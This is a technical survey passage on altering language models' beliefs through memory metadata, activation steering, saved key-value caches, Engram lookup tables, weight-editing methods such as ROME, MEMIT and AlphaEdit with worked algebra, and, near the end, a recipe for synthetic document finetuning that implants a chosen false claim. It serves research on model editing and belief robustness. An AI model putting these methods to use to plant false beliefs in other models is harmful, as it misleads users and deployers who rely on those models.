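| Field | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The baker, in chat | Tested: authority labels reduced misuse |
| Certainty | The baker thinks so but hasn't checked | Tested: preserving doubt reduced wrong decisions |
| Date | 3 November 2026 | Tested: dates helped models choose the current version |
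| Scope | Test oven only | Partly tested: a mismatched scope label helped, but not reliably |
| Replaces | An earlier note giving 350°F | Tested: overwriting worked when the system matched the facts correctly |
| Copied into | Weekly bakery summary | Tested: complete records made it possible to delete copies |
| Review date | 3 December 2026 | Proposal |

These fields must survive later rewriting. In a separate study, *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) asked models to compress notes that gave a claim's source and certainty either in labelled fields or in brackets after the claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the claim's status in 30% of cases with labelled fields and 14% with brackets, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved it in 56% and 41%. A repeat on Haiku with 60 new claims found almost the same gap. The compression was extreme, with eight notes reduced to 25 words or fewer, and Haiku lost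 the status of most claims even with labels.

Ordinary code can also discard metadata. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a system that merged similar lessons and rebuilt their metadata from a fixed list of fields. The list omitted the number of past experiences supporting each lesson, which a later step needed to choose between lessons. The developers added an automatic test to check that merging does not change the total support.

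When sources conflict, an agent needs more than a rule that the newest claim wins. If the baker says 450°F and the oven's manual says 350°F, the later claim isn't necessarily better. Labelled fields helped least in these cases because Kwon's format had only one slot for the source. An agent could reasonably store both claims with their own sources and ask before acting, but Kwon didn't test a format with several sources.

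Review dates also remain a proposal, and no single period would suit every claim, since a person's clearance can change overnight but their date of birth never changes. Even an outdated claim may be worth keeping. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) gives the example of an old employment record, which is misleading when someone asks about a user's current employer but correct when they ask about a previous job. The paper's method keeps the record and determines for each question whether it should affect the answer. In one set of tests, the agent did worst when nothing was forgotten and second worst when the system chose what to forget without considering the question.

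## Changing activations, cached states and added memory modules

External memory puts text back into the context window. A developer with access to the model's internals can instead add a vector to the activations, reload keys and values saved from earlier processing, or write to a lookup table inside the network. All three methods leave the attention and feed-forward weights unchanged.

### Steering with a direction

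Activation steering starts with two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as truthful and untruthful completions of the same prompts. The researcher runs the model on both, records the activations h at one layer and subtracts the averages:

v = mean(h | truthful) − mean(h | untruthful)

Later, while the model processes new text, the software adds this direction at the chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

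The magnitude of α sets how far the activations move, and its sign sets whether they move towards the truthful set (positive) or away from it (negative). The same α can have a much larger effect along some directions than others, so *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) scaled its shifts in standard deviations.

The addition doesn't change the weights, so the next run without it computes h as before. Within a session, some of the effect can persist after the addition stops, because the cache still holds altered keys and values for tokens processed during steering, and anything the model wrote stays in the context window. In Ou's haiku experiment, altering the activations while the models read the prompt was enough to make them write about the wrong topic and defend it afterwards.

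A direction captures every difference between the two sets of texts, and they rarely differ in only one claim. A vector built from recipes at 450°F and 350°F would probably also capture heat in general, the digits and the oddness of the hotter recipes. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) describes this problem for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The usual method compares agreeing and disagreeing answers, so the direction may mix sycophancy with the content of the answer. The paper instead keeps the answer fixed and varies whether the user states a belief.

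Directions for truth have the same problem. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) found that a direction computed as a simple difference of averages also affected reasoning that was already correct, 0.394 times as strongly as it affected faulty reasoning. In an example from *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026), the unsteered model drifted off topic, while the model steered towards truth wrote about penguins in the Antarctic, as the prompt required. This difference looks at least as much like a gain in coherence as a gain in truthfulness.

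*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) tested whether such a direction controls a model's verdicts on factual statements. The researchers built a vector from 80% of the statements and applied it to the rest. At the best layer and strength, the vector switched the verdict between true and false in almost all cases for every model except Qwen.

This is strong evidence of changed output, but not of an injected belief. The vector flipped verdicts on statements it wasn't built from, so it doesn't single out one claim and leave the rest alone. A one-word verdict also doesn't show that the model would use the reversed claim in a task. A truth probe can't settle the matter either, if it reads the layer where the vector goes in. With the probe's weights w from the earlier formula,

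w·h′ = w·h + α(w·v)

so any vector that points the probe's way raises its score automatically.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a weaker effect when steering at layer 15 with a fixed strength. Most directions built for one domain improved truthfulness, but mainly by making the model more confident in answers it already had right. They seldom turned wrong answers into right ones. This is compatible with the verdict experiment's result because that experiment used the layer and strength that flipped the most answers. The weaker result is discouraging for injection, since a false claim has to replace knowledge the model already has.

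### Saving and restoring keys and values

The key-value cache holds a key and a value for every token at each attention layer. In many current models, the pair for a token at position t is

k_t = R_t W_K x_t

v_t = W_V x_t

where x_t is the activation entering the layer, W_K and W_V are the layer's weight matrices, and R_t rotates the key by an angle that depends on the position. This scheme is called rotary position embedding.

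A developer can save these vectors for a passage, from every layer, and load them into a later session. The model then continues as if it had just read the passage, without reading it again.

The saved state works only with the model that produced it. Another model has different weight matrices, and often a different number of layers, so the vectors would be meaningless in that model. Even finetuning the same model can make an old cache inaccurate.

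A saved key also depends on its position. *KVBoost* (2026) gives the example of a key saved at position 50, which must be rotated by a further 1,000 positions before the model can use it at position 1,050. This correction is exact in principle, but it fixes only the position. The activation x_t also depends on all the text before it, so "cakes bake at 450°F" produces one state when it stands alone and another after "this recipe contains an error". *KV Packet* (2026) therefore treats a saved cache as valid only at the same position and after the same prefix. *InferScale* (2026), which stores facts about users in saved caches, notes that rotating the keys doesn't make facts read separately equivalent to facts read together.

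For the same reason, correcting a cached document is much harder than editing a line in a text file. If a developer changes 450°F to 350°F near the start of the document, the keys and values of all later tokens may change. *PatchKV* (2026) explains that correcting their positions can't repair them, even where the later words are the same.

In *Smarter and Cheaper at Once*, Schelpe (2026) restored saved states at their original positions and got outputs bit-for-bit identical to those from a fresh reading. A restored claim should therefore be exactly as convincing to the model as the same claim in the prompt, and the model should give it up just as easily when challenged.

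Schelpe used the method to give Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, a library of verified solutions. Its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 80.0% to 93.3%. Eight problems that the model had never solved within a budget of 401,026 tokens took 61 tokens in total once the solutions were in the cache, because the model was recalling them. A 31-billion-weight version solved all seven problems held out from the library, which suggests that it could also apply stored solutions to new problems. Neither experiment tested whether the model would defend a false claim from its cache.

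Schelpe calls the restoring step grafting. It is unrelated to adapter grafting, which transfers a learned weight change from a pretrained model to its post-trained version.

### Lookup tables inside the network

Some recent models contain a large table of vectors that they consult while reading. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, introduced a version called Engram. At each token, the module does three things:

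1. Lookup: it takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, and puts each sequence through eight hash functions, which turn it into row numbers. The 16 rows together form a memory vector e.
2. Gating: it compares e with the current activation h and computes a number g between 0 and 1.
3. Insertion: it multiplies the memory by g and adds it to the activation.

Without a small smoothing step, the formulas are

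g = sigmoid(norm(h)·norm(W_K e)/√d)

h′ = h + g W_V e

where W_K and W_V now belong to the memory module and d is the length of h. The last line has the same form as steering. The difference is that the added vector depends on the most recent words, and its strength depends on the context. The gate opens on fixed phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and tends towards zero when the memory conflicts with the context. This matters for injection, because the gate may suppress a false entry that clashes with the rest of the text.

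Cheng, Tian and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion weights each, one of which used some of its weights for an Engram table instead of ordinary computation. The model with the table scored 60.4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 55.9 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, while the other scored 57.4 and 50.9. When the researchers switched the table off, the model kept 93% of its score on C3, a reading test, but only 29% on TriviaQA, a trivia test. The drop may overstate the table's role because the model had never trained without it, but it suggests that much of the model's factual recall depends on table rows that a developer can find and change.

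In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) filled such a table with activations from another model. They ran that model once on three million common sequences of two to four tokens and saved its activation at the end of each. A smaller model, trained from scratch alongside the frozen table, looks up the longest sequence that matches its recent text. If nothing matches, it uses an ordinary Engram table. The smaller model also learns matrices that translate the saved activations into its own, so it can use vectors from a different model, which a saved cache does not allow.

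| Average score on nine benchmarks | No memory table | Engram | Memory Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion trainable weights | 51.95 | 52.43 | 53.86 |
| 0.92 billion trainable weights | 45.62 | 45.03 | 46.98 |

Both rows use Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the source of the saved activations. Other source models helped less, and activations from Qwen's deeper layers sometimes made results worse. The grafted memory changed the smaller model's predictions and improved its general performance, but the researchers never inserted a chosen fact, so the experiments don't show whether the method can implant a belief. Attaching a new table to an already trained model is only a proposal.

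### Writing a fact into the table

Lookup tables are now used outside research models. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram layers in two of its blocks, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a similar gated design. Unlike a steering vector, a fact that a developer writes into the table's rows is available in every session. It also takes up no space in the prompt.

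*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) uses the rows to store facts about individual users, such as the name of a user's cardiologist. Each fact changes about 16 rows. On unrelated text, these edits raised the model's prediction error by 0.00005 bits per byte, compared with 1.78 for a LoRA adapter trained on the same kind of facts. Li handles reasoning about the facts separately, with one adapter that is trained on other users and shared by everyone. This adapter helps the model answer indirect questions, such as where the user should go for a heart check-up. Combining the rows with the shared adapter was 5.6 times as accurate on indirect questions as giving each user their own adapter.

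Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, edited facts in LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 31.4 billion of its 68.5 billion weights in such tables. To change an actress's mother tongue from French to English, their method first has the model write four other phrasings of the statement. It then searches for a vector that makes the model predict "English" when added to the memory output at her name. This is in effect a steering vector for one fact. The last step spreads it over the rows that the phrasings use:

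minimise ‖AU − B‖² + Σ_j λ_j‖u_j‖²

Each row of A records which token sequences are looked up for one phrasing, B contains the desired changes, and U contains the row updates u_j. The penalty λ_j is larger for short or common sequences, which unrelated text is more likely to contain.

After 2,000 edits, the model rated the new answer above the old one on 99.5% of the edited prompts and 97.0% of unseen paraphrases. Without the four extra phrasings, the paraphrase figure was 75.0%, because changing the wording changes which rows are looked up. Accuracy on related facts that should have stayed the same fell only from 86.8% to 85.2%.

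Questions that combine several facts were much harder. One pair of edits made the football coach Fernando Santos a British citizen and Emmerson Mnangagwa the UK's head of state, and the question was who leads Santos's country of citizenship.

| Facts to combine | Direct answer | After step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 36.9% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 15.1% |

Reasoning probably helps because writing out "Fernando Santos is a citizen of" triggers the edited rows. The scores with reasoning are higher than those of every other editing method in the study, but far below the roughly 94% expected if the model recalled each of two facts 97% of the time and made no other errors. This comparison is rough because the recall and reasoning tests used different facts and scoring rules. The experiments show excellent recall and some ability to reason with the new facts. Cai and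 colleagues didn't argue with the model or ask it to find the error, so they provide no evidence about how firmly it holds the new facts.

*Writability and the Pathway* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can learn to complete a sentence stating a fact without reliably answering questions about that fact. The researchers attached new memory modules to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and trained them on 50 invented facts, each in a single sentence such as "Altherion was founded in the year 1380". With every version of the method, the model completed all 50 sentences correctly. When the researchers asked for the same facts as questions, no answer matched exactly. Some answers failed only because of their format, but just 5.3% of responses contained the right words. At the last token of each trained sentence's prompt, all 24 lookups in each module hit rows that training had changed,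 which didn't happen for any of the questions.

Training the module's shared matrices as well as its rows raised the figure to 28.7%. But when asked about 50 invented subjects it had never seen, this version gave another subject's answer 31.3% of the time, up from 4.0%. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from the model giving familiar answers to any question of the right type.

Gao and colleagues also wrote to the tables of two production models. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, they tried to make a chosen token the most likely next one for 132 prompts. It was already the most likely for 39, and the edits succeeded for the other 93. Six trials on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced one success and one case where the chosen token stopped being the most likely. The DeepSeek trials used a weaker search method, which had succeeded on only 2 of 13 comparable Qwen targets, so the results are weak evidence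 about which model is easier to edit. For both models, the researchers scored only the first token of the answer. They restored the Qwen table after each trial, so no two of those edits were in place at the same time.

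## Editing individual facts in the weights

Changing one fact in most language models means altering weights that also help recall many others, because these models have no lookup table with rows for particular phrases. Locate-and-edit methods use linear algebra to find the change to a weight matrix that produces the new fact and disturbs everything else as little as possible.

### Where a model recalls a fact

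Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their technique, causal tracing, runs the model three times. The first run is normal. In the second, they add noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which makes the right answer, Seattle, less likely. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one activation from the first run. If Seattle becomes likely again, that activation matters for recalling the fact.

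Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring a feed-forward module's output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers look up facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the sentence.

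A feed-forward module contains two matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the incoming activation into a vector k. The second, W, turns k into the module's output:

v = Wk

In the locate-and-edit view, k is a key that identifies the subject and v is a value that encodes facts about it. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.) An edit changes W so that the same key produces a different value.

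### The ROME update

Meng, Bau and colleagues' editing method is called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. Suppose a developer wants the model to believe that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English. ROME takes three steps:

1. It finds the key by running the model on about 50 short random texts that end in her name and averaging k at the last token.
2. It searches for a value v that makes "English" likely when it replaces the module's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Danielle Darrieux is a" close to the original, so that she remains an actress.
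3. It calculates a change ΔW that makes the matrix map k to v.

The calculation also uses the residual r = v − Wk, which is the gap between the desired output and the current one, and the vector u = C⁻¹k. The matrix C is the average of k′k′ᵀ over keys k′ that the researchers collect from Wikipedia text, and it shows which directions are most common among ordinary keys.

The edit must close the gap, so ΔW k = r. Many matrices do this, and ROME chooses the one with the smallest average squared effect on ordinary keys:

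minimise average ‖ΔW k′‖² = trace(ΔW C ΔWᵀ), subject to ΔW k = r

Using a Lagrange multiplier a (a vector, since the constraint has one equation per output dimension) and setting the derivative to zero gives

ΔW C = a kᵀ, so ΔW = a uᵀ

Substituting this into the constraint gives a(uᵀk) = r, and therefore

ΔW = r uᵀ / (uᵀk)

The vector r determines what the edit adds to the output, and u determines how much of r it adds for each key. The edit shifts the output for any other key k′ by r(uᵀk′)/(uᵀk), which is zero only if uᵀk′ is zero.

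A two-dimensional example makes this concrete. Let W be the identity matrix, C = diag(2, 1), k = (1, 1) and v = (3, 1). Then r = (2, 0), u = (1/2, 1) and uᵀk = 3/2, so

ΔW = [[2/3, 4/3], [0, 0]]

The edited key now gives (3, 1), as intended. But the edit also changes the output for key (1, 0) from (1, 0) to (5/3, 0), and for key (0, 1) from (0, 1) to (4/3, 1). The second shift is twice as large because ordinary keys use the second direction less, as measured by C, so a disturbance in that direction does less harm on average. The shift is still a problem if the fact stored at (0, 1) is important.

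### Many edits at once and protected knowledge

ROME handles one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, handles thousands in one calculation. It puts the new keys side by side in a matrix K₁ and the residuals in a matrix R:

ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ = λC, where λ sets the weight of old knowledge relative to the new facts; a typical value is 15,000. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT finds the best compromise by least squares. In the example with λ = 1, MEMIT's update is [[0.4, 0.8], [0, 0]]. The output for the edited key is then (2.2, 1), only 60% of the way to the target, but the outputs for the other two keys also change less.

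MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights). It edits these layers in order and recalculates the activations after each one.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 facts from zsRE, a set of questions with real answers, into GPT-J. The edited model answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of their paraphrases correctly. Its accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6%, almost the same as the unedited model's 27.0%. After 10,000 successive edits with ROME, accuracy was 21.0% on the edited questions, 19.6% on paraphrases and 0.9% on unrelated questions.

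AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEdit*, tries to leave chosen knowledge completely untouched. It uses a projection matrix P that removes the part of a key lying in directions the protected keys use. In an idealised form, the update for one fact is

ΔW = r (Pk)ᵀ / (kᵀPk)

If the protected key in the example is (1, 0), then P = diag(0, 1), Pk = (0, 1) and

ΔW = [[0, 2], [0, 0]]

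The edited key still gives (3, 1) and the key (1, 0) still gives (1, 0). The whole side effect is now on (0, 1), whose output becomes (2, 1). If the key to edit lay entirely in protected directions, Pk would be zero and the edit would be impossible.

The real method adds regularisation, which keeps the change small, and a term for earlier edits, whose keys form the matrix K_p:

ΔW = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

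With no earlier edits, this gives [[0, 1], [0, 0]] in the example, so the regularised update moves the output only halfway to its target. The shortfall shrinks as the unprotected part of the key gets longer. The protection is also approximate, because Fang and colleagues estimate the protected directions from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and treat a direction as free if those facts barely use it.

The AlphaEdit paper reports the results of making 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B from CounterFact, a set of false statements such as "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English." An edit succeeds on this benchmark if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one. AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of edited prompts and 94.2% of paraphrases, while MEMIT succeeded on 65.7% and 64.7%. A model that had lost all its knowledge would still score about 50% by chance, so MEMIT did only about 15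 percentage points better than such a model.

### Consequences that an edit misses

An edit that passes these tests may have done little more than link a name to a word. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to say that Danielle Darrieux's mother language is English, then asked them to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The models still answered "English". All nine editing methods failed on such negated prompts across four datasets. When the researchers edited in the negated sentence instead, the model again answered "English", whether or not the prompt contained "not".

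The calculation helps explain this. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activation at "Darrieux" is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". In both cases the edited matrix outputs a value selected in the search to make "English" likely. The search did not require a different answer for sentences that call for one.

Negation is an imperfect test, because even unedited language models can handle it badly and a sentence with "is not" can have many valid endings. In a cleaner test, the researchers asked the models whether the edited statement was true or false. Every method did much worse on it than when the expected answer was the target word itself. This result fits AlphaEdit's failure on nearly all of the belief-depth tests described earlier.

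More distant consequences depend on keys that the edit didn't change. If Darrieux's mother tongue is English, she belongs on a list of actresses who grew up speaking it. A request for such a list doesn't contain her name, so it doesn't produce the edited key. The model could still reach the right answer by recalling each actress in turn, but the edit doesn't make it more likely to do so.

In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) made roughly 17,000 edits to Mistral 7B, based on real changes in Wikidata. The edited model scored 78.9% on questions about the edited facts, about 40 points more than a version whose edits had almost no effect. On questions that required combining facts, it scored 37.2%, a gain of only 7 points.

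### How one edit undoes another

Later finetuning can remove an edit, and so can another edit. In the ROME example, the first edit changed the output for the key (0, 1) to (4/3, 1). If the developer edits that output back to (0, 1), the formula gives ΔW = [[0, −4/3], [0, 0]]. This repairs the output for (0, 1), but the key from the first edit, (1, 1), now gives (5/3, 1) instead of (3, 1), so two-thirds of the original edit is lost.

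In general, if the second edit has key k₂, residual r₂ and u₂ = C⁻¹k₂, it shifts the output for an earlier key k₁ by

r₂ (u₂ᵀk₁) / (u₂ᵀk₂)

The shift disappears only when the keys don't overlap in this sense. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) derived such an interference term for long series of edits. They found overlapping keys in every model they examined and consider this overlap the fundamental reason repeated editing fails.

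Solving for both edits together avoids the conflict. In the example, the joint solution is [[2, 0], [0, 0]], which gives (3, 1) for the first key and (0, 1) for the second. The disturbance moves to (1, 0), whose output becomes (3, 0). In two dimensions, two edits leave no room for more. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, so there is room for many edits, but not an unlimited number.

In *The Labyrinth and the Thread*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that edits made in sequence can add up to exactly this joint solution. Each new calculation has to include the keys from all earlier steps:

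ΔW_t = R_t K_tᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + … + K_tK_tᵀ)⁻¹

They argue that AlphaEdit is stable because of this record of earlier edits, not because of its projection. When they kept the projection but dropped the record, Llama 3 began to write strings of place names and brackets. They then put back the terms for general knowledge that the projection is supposed to make unnecessary, and the model's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, rose from 0.014 to 0.548, close to its 0.562 before editing.

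Other methods depended just as heavily on the record of earlier edits. PRUNE, which limits the size of updates, succeeded on 99.9% of 2,000 CounterFact edits when its calculation accounted for earlier edits, and on 56.3% when it didn't. RECT, which keeps only the weight changes that are largest relative to the original weights, succeeded on 99.9% and 60.4%, respectively.

A perfect record causes problems when a fact changes twice. If a developer edits a president's name and then edits it again after the next election, the calculation fits both answers to the same key, and the result falls somewhere between them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues give a version of the formula that removes the outdated pair first. As with overwriting in a memory store, this works only if the system detects that the two edits concern the same fact.

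### Growing weights and disturbed directions

Keeping a record isn't enough to prevent collapse, because AlphaEdit keeps one and still collapses. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEdit broke down on Llama 3 8B after about 4,000 CounterFact edits made one at a time. Collapse also tends to be sudden. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-J first erode other facts slowly, and then the model fails abruptly.

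Liu, Zhu and colleagues trace the sudden failure to a feedback loop in the size of the weights. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix, ROME's update changes the squared norm of W (the sum of its squared entries) by

‖W_new‖² − ‖W_old‖² = (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

The matrix therefore grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. If C is replaced by the identity in the earlier example, one edit raises the squared norm from 2 to 6. In real models, the researchers found that larger weights make the search in step 2 produce longer values, which enlarge the weights further, so the weights grow roughly exponentially.

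Their remedy, Norm-Anchor Scaling, needs one extra line of code. Before writing each value into the matrix, it keeps the direction of v but rescales its length to a constant τ, the typical length of new values on the unedited model:

v ← τ v / ‖v‖

The researchers added this line to MEMIT, PRUNE, RECT and AlphaEdit. Average success across edited prompts, paraphrases and neighbouring facts rose from 51.9% to 89.3% on CounterFact with Llama 3 8B. They compared each editor with its rescaled version at the point where the original had collapsed. The result fairly measures how much rescaling helps at that point, but would exaggerate the gain early in a sequence, when the originals still worked. MEMIT collapsed after 1,500 edits instead of 400. AlphaEdit originally collapsed after 4,000 edits, but with rescaling it had not collapsed when the test ended at about 21,000. Rescaling also did little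 harm when the researchers made single edits to a fresh model.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, look at which parts of the matrix the edits damage. They use the singular value decomposition, which writes W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each piece detects one input direction q, multiplies it by a strength σ and produces one output direction p. Keeping only the strongest pieces, which made up 5% of the total strength, preserved about 63% of Llama 3 8B's performance on a set of language tasks. Random changes to the strong directions caused sharp damage, while changes of the same size to the weak ones caused almost none.

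The team then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds of 100. The edits and the model's general abilities held up for about ten rounds but had almost completely collapsed by the twentieth. By then, the strongest directions had rotated nearly 90 degrees from the originals.

REVIVE takes the update from any editor and deletes every component that reads from or writes to a strong direction. After 10,000 edits in groups of 100, editors with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of Llama 3's original performance on the language tasks, whereas MEMIT without REVIVE had fallen to near zero by 3,000 edits. In a longer test of 20,000 CounterFact edits, adding REVIVE to an editor raised its success on edited prompts by an average of 75%.

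The table combines both teams' CounterFact results for Llama 3 8B. The last column shows how often the model still assigns a higher probability to the original answer than to the new one for similar, unedited subjects.

| Editor | Edits | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7% | 9% | 90% |
| MEMIT | 10,000, in groups of 100 | 62% | 55% | 48% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 10,000, in groups of 100 | 96% | 85% | 62% |
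| MEMIT | 20,877, one at a time | 51% | 51% | 49% |
| AlphaEdit | 20,877, one at a time | 66% | 59% | 50% |
| Norm-Anchor Scaling | 20,877, one at a time | 98% | 83% | 60% |

Both remedies keep the edits working, but neither protects neighbouring facts well. The score for those facts falls from 90% to about 60%, not far above chance. "Stable" in this literature therefore means that the model still functions and retains its edits, not that its other beliefs are unchanged.

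The need for a remedy also varies between models. On Qwen2.5 7B, plain AlphaEdit still worked after the full stream of edits. It succeeded on 85% of edited prompts, compared with 90% with norm anchoring, and did slightly better than norm anchoring on paraphrases.

### Running normalisation

A third group of editors survives long sequences by standardising the numbers behind each update. UltraEdit, one of them, starts from the key and from the gradient, the direction in which the module's output should move to make the new answer more likely. It joins the two into one vector z and rescales every entry:

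z̃ = (z − m) / s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that entry over all edits so far. A regularised least-squares calculation then turns the result into a weight change. As edits accumulate, m and s become better estimates, so the part of the gradient that all edits share drops out and mostly the part specific to each fact remains. Ma and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions this keeps updates bounded and makes those for unrelated facts nearly perpendicular to each other. One assumption is that the gradient statistics drift less and less over time, which they could check only indirectly.

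They also report that later edits work better when the model has already received the earlier ones than when editing starts in the middle of the sequence. Their editor, StableEdit, exploits this by making a few practice edits first, and it also corrects for correlations between entries of the gradient. After 500,000 Wikidata edits in groups of 100, Mistral 7B answered 74.5% of edited questions correctly, Llama 3 8B 72.4% and GPT-J 71.5%. An edit takes about 0.1 seconds on Llama 3, compared with 6 seconds for AlphaEdit.

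Ma and colleagues describe normalisation as the core of this stability, because removing it from StableEdit on Mistral cut the score from 78.9% to 39.1%. But the unedited model also scored 39.1%, and its other scores match almost as closely, so the edits in this test had no effect without normalisation. This shows that StableEdit needs normalisation to write facts at all, but not that normalisation prevents collapse. Their measurements of update size and direction are better evidence for that.

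UltraEdit also looks weaker under other conditions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran it on Llama 3 8B with the full CounterFact stream, one edit at a time. It succeeded on only 60% of edited prompts and kept 44% of neighbouring facts. Ma and colleagues always edited in groups of 100 and didn't use CounterFact, so either difference could explain the gap.

### Which explanation fits best

These accounts of collapse are more compatible than their titles suggest. Overlapping keys explain why one edit disturbs another. They don't explain why a model keeps working through hundreds of edits and then fails within a few hundred more, but exponential growth in the weights does. The equivalence proof from Wang, Zhang and colleagues takes the new value vectors as given, while the feedback loop makes those vectors longer, so both results can be right. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also stopped their experiments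 at 2,000 edits, before the point at which AlphaEdit reportedly collapses.

The effects of weight growth are hard to separate from those of damaged directions. In one GPT-J layer, 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the weight norm from 106 to 20,947. With REVIVE, it reached only 163, although REVIVE does not explicitly limit the norm. REVIVE's success could come from protecting the strong directions, from keeping the weights small, or from both. An experiment that held the norm fixed while rotating the directions would help to settle this, but neither team reports one.

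Most plausibly, overlap creates small errors, growing values amplify them, and the model loses its general abilities once the errors reach the strong directions. The difference matters little in practice to a developer, because both remedies can be added to existing editors and address the same failure.

### Editing under realistic questioning

Most of these scores come from tests that make answering easier than it is in ordinary use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers and asked the questions again under ordinary conditions. Their benchmark, QAEdit, contains 19,249 questions from three established datasets. In the table, the first two columns of results are for single edits to Llama 2 7B Chat, each starting from the original model. The last column is for 1,000 edits in sequence.

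| Method | Usual test | Realistic test | Realistic test after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 100% | 61.1% | 53.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% |
| Average of six methods | 96.8% | 38.5% | 12.4% |

The usual test uses teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the model receives the question together with the correct answer and predicts all the answer's tokens in one pass. A mistake on the first token therefore can't affect the prediction of the second. The test also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides whatever the model would have generated next.

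Measured accuracy depends heavily on whether answers are truncated. With ordinary instructions in the prompt, Llama 3 8B edited by ROME was right 78.3% of the time when the researchers cut its answers to length, and 55.6% when it stopped by itself. Some edited models gave the right name and then kept repeating it. Others added something false, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The realistic score, without truncation, therefore counts both models that never learned the fact and models that stated it but didn't stop there. Both failures matter to a user, but only the first means that the edit didn't work as a way of storing the fact.

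Finetuning led after 1,000 edits, but the model kept only 7.2% of its correct answers to unrelated questions. Larger batches helped MEMIT, which did best on Llama 3 8B when it made all 1,000 edits in one calculation, but it still scored below 30%. A developer with a growing list of corrections may therefore do better to keep the original weights and recompute the whole batch each time the list grows than to edit an already edited model.

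Yang and colleagues published these results before the 2026 remedies appeared, and the main scores for those remedies still come from the older benchmarks. Norm anchoring, REVIVE and StableEdit may well narrow the gap in the last column. They can do less about the middle column, where even the best locate-and-edit methods fail almost half the time on a single edit to an undamaged model.

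## Writing documents that implant a belief

Locate-and-edit methods calculate a weight change for one short statement. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) instead changes the weights through ordinary training, so the developer's main job is to write the training text. Several later teams follow a procedure from Wang and colleagues, who adapted earlier pipelines and released their code.

### From one claim to a corpus

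For the cake claim, the recipe has eight steps:

1. Claim: the developer chooses the statement to implant, that cakes bake at 450°F.
2. Universe context: the developer describes, over several paragraphs, a world in which this is true. The description might explain that high heat makes the batter rise quickly and gives a dark crust. Such details make the claim more believable and answer questions it raises, such as why the cakes don't burn.
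3. Key facts: the developer condenses the description into short statements, such as "bakers preheat the oven to 450°F" and "recipes call for frozen butter".
4. Document types: for each key fact, a language model lists kinds of text that might mention it online.
5. Document ideas: the model turns each type into specific plans. "Recipe" might become "a lemon cake for a school fair".
6. Full texts: the model writes several documents for each idea, with the universe context in its prompt.
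7. Critique and revision: the model checks each document and rewrites it, removing errors such as a stray 350°F or a placeholder like "[Name Here]".
8. Training: the developer finetunes the target model to predict each next token of the documents, as in pretraining.

These invented lines illustrate how three documents could reinforce the claim differently:

| Document | Sample line | What it links to 450°F |
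|---|---|---|
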